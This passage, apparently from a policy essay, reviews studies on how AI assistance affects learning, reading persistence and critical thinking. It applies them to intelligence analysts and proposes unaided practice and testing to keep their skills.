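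The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.01), or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50 per cent for the AI group and 67 per cent for the group without AI, a slightly wider gap. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people without AI had encountered more errors, with a median of three compared with one for the AI group.

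Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code and pasted it in | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked it to find or fix faults | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
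| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Took the code, then asked about it until they understood | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

People who asked the AI only about concepts did about as well as the group without AI. However, participants chose how to use the AI, and more capable programmers may have chosen this approach. The groups were also very small.

A later paper, *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), tested AI agents, which are closer to what the CIA plans. In the experiment, 54 students built a simple game with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short, general snippets. Students with the agent produced more accurate code but did much worse on questions about how their own code worked. Those with weak backgrounds submitted code as accurate as stronger students' code but understood it less. If the same happens in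 an analytic office, a supervisor who sees only finished papers will not know which analysts need help.

### Reading comprehension and critical thinking

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 participants in total. One trial tested reading, which is most of what analysts do, with questions like those in US college entrance tests. Half the participants answered five questions with an AI that could give them the answers, then lost it without warning. They answered 76 per cent of the last three questions correctly, compared with 89 per cent for people who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped more questions, 8 per cent compared with 1 per cent.

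Fifteen minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to make anyone lose the ability to read. Some of the drop may come from reluctance to make an effort, since participants had just lost a convenient helper and their pay did not depend on right answers. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the drop lasted until the next day. It could still matter to an agency if analysts who are used to instant answers give up sooner on difficult reports.

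How people used the AI again seemed to matter in a larger trial with fractions. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems alone, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 77 per cent for people who never had AI. As with the programmers, participants chose their own approach, though the groups had scored about the same beforehand.

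Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly. The participants described 936 tasks from their actual jobs and reported thinking critically in 59 per cent of them. They reported it less often when they were more confident in the AI and more often when they were confident in themselves. They also said their thinking had shifted from producing material to checking it and fitting it to their needs.

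This survey cannot show that AI weakens critical thinking, though it is sometimes taken as proof. Participants rated their own thinking, on one occasion, and nobody knows how they thought before they had AI. Thinking less about a task that the AI does well may also be a sensible choice.

### When an office thinks alike

Lee and colleagues use the term "mechanised convergence" for the tendency of people with generative AI to produce less varied results than people without it. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, which found that AI improved individuals' creative work but made the work as a whole less diverse. Variety matters less in intelligence than in fiction, because analysts should agree if the evidence points one way. But an intelligence office still needs to consider a variety of explanations before it settles on one.

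An invented example shows how every analyst could improve while the office gets worse. Five analysts independently list possible reasons for a foreign army's exercise, and each has a 20 per cent chance of thinking of the true but unusual one. The chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

Now suppose all five start from the same AI's list and add nothing to it. If the AI includes the true reason 40 per cent of the time, each analyst is twice as likely as before to consider it. But the chance that anyone in the office considers it falls from 67 to 40 per cent.

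The loss depends on analysts adding nothing of their own, which they may be tempted to do if the list comes early. In *Who's Sense is This*, Cheng and Houben (2026) cite research in which people analysing a problem together risked fixing on a colleague's early insight before examining it properly. They argue, but have not tested, that AI could have the same effect on crime investigators, for instance by joining incomplete clues into a persuasive chain.

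### What carries over to intelligence

Analysts who practice less should lose skill too, but the effects may differ in size. Spotting a growth on a screen is a fast visual skill, while judging a foreign leader's intentions draws on years of knowledge that may fade more slowly. The programming result better fits an analyst who has just moved to an unfamiliar country desk and has to learn it while producing work.

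Analysts differ from programmers most in the feedback they get. Programmers learn from errors that the computer reports within seconds, but an analyst who misreads a source may not find out for years, so most of the correction comes from mentors and editors. Pfaff's worry about mentoring is therefore more serious for analysts than it would be for programmers.

Slow feedback also makes a decline hard to detect. Suppose an office's accuracy falls from 75 to 69 per cent, about the same drop in percentage points as the Polish doctors'. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, the office would need roughly 870 scored judgements from before the change and 870 from after. Twenty analysts who each make two scorable judgements a month would take almost two years to produce each set, and the agency would probably have replaced the AI by then.

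### Is the loss worth worrying about?

Some skills are no longer needed. Few people would want analysts to practise sorting reports by hand if software does it reliably, and the case for letting a skill go gets stronger as AI improves. Software engineers already report breaking problems into parts less often and using debugging tools less when they work with AI, according to *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026). This change in how they work does not show that their software has got worse.

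An agency should be slower to give up a skill that analysts need for checking the AI or for learning something harder. Liu and colleagues give the example of fractions. A calculator can do them, but a student who never understands them will struggle with algebra. Judging whether an informant could have known what he reported is a similarly basic skill for analysts.

AI could also teach. It is available at any hour, and a beginner may ask it things they would be embarrassed to ask a colleague. The better results for people who asked for hints or explanations are encouraging. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which ordinary access to GPT-4 harmed high-school students' later unaided work, and a version set up as a tutor reduced that harm but did not eliminate it. A shared tutor might teach every new analyst the same theory of a country, so it would be a poor replacement for several mentors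 who disagree.

SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit* reports that the CIA wants AI to free officers from routine sifting of data for critical thinking, mentoring and high-stakes judgement. This would be a real gain, especially if experienced analysts spent the time with beginners. But it is only a plan, and AI did not save the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment significant time. Any hours saved will not go to mentoring if managers use them to order more papers. An agency could check whether mentoring increases by recording how many hours senior analysts spend with junior ones before and after it adopts AI.

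### Keeping the skill

Regular work without AI is the obvious remedy, but no trial has shown how much analysts would need, and the Polish result suggests that a little may not be enough. In the three months after AI arrived, those doctors each performed an average of 34 examinations without it, and detection fell in these examinations. If AI caused the fall, mixing aided and unaided work did not prevent it. The Norwegian result suggests that a longer break from AI might restore the skill, so agencies could compare an unaided week with unaided papers spread through the month.

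They would also have to make sure the work was unaided. In Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, 35 per cent of the people supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 per cent still did after clearer instructions. An agency can switch the assistant off on its own network, which is more dependable than a rule against using it.

Drafting before the AI does is a sensible default for beginners. It shows them the gaps in their own argument, gives a mentor something to discuss, and helps keep the office's first ideas varied. But there is little evidence for that exact order. The two programmers with the highest scores took the AI's code first and then questioned it until they understood it, so the effort to understand may matter more than who writes first. A beginner could draft alone, ask the AI for criticism, and then explain to a mentor which criticisms to accept. The mentor's time is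 the scarcest resource in this exercise and probably the one most worth protecting.

Periodic tests without AI would show whether any of this works. Finished papers are a poor substitute for these tests, as the students with coding agents showed. To check that analysts understand the papers they sign, an agency could adapt the questions that Balepur and colleagues asked about each student's own code. A week after publishing a paper, an analyst would explain, without looking at it, which report the main judgement depends on and what would change if that source turned out to be lying.

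Tests on old cases with known answers would measure skill more directly. Agencies should start them before analysts begin working with AI, because they can't measure an analyst's earlier ability afterwards. If some offices received the AI six months later than others, researchers could compare the two groups over the same period. The season or the subject matter would then be a much less likely explanation for any difference between the groups than for the decline in Poland.
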